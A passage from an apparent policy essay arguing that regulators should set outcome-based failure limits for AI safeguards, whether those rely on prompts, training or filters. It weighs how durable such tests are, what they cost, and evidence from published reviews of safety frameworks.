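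A regulator could instead set a limit on failures and let developers meet it with any combination of prompts, training and filters. The AI Security Institute comes close by asking for evidence that safeguards meet stated requirements, whatever technique they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for companies to pair each risk threshold with a measurable threshold for how well their mitigations work. Appendix 3.3 of the EU's Code is also consistent with this approach, since its testing rule applies to every kind of measure.

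A wrong dose does the same harm whether a prompt, a filter or a trained refusal failed to stop it. Holding all three to the same standard of proof would keep the regulator's focus on that harm. Developers would gain nothing by relabelling a prompt as part of the design, and regulators wouldn't have to assume that training is reliable.

But a test result describes a product on the day it was tested, and a developer can adjust a prompt to suit the test in an afternoon, then change it again after passing. A month later, a product that passed because of its prompt could therefore pose a very different risk from one that passed because of its training.

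The regulator could address this by making the test cover how long the protection lasts and who can remove it. Developers would have to pass the test in each product and through each route to the model, including against attackers who adapt their methods. They would also have to repeat it after every relevant prompt edit. An instruction meant to protect a downloadable model would get no credit, because the tester could delete it. The regulator might not need a special rule for prompts if it used this test.

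Such a test would be expensive, and someone would have to set the limit. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and scored every one below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, so a regulator probably couldn't rely on developers to choose a suitable limit. Reviewing the results also takes time. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one round of comments on a single safety case. A regulator that could afford to test and review only a few models might have to use a cheaper rule for the rest.
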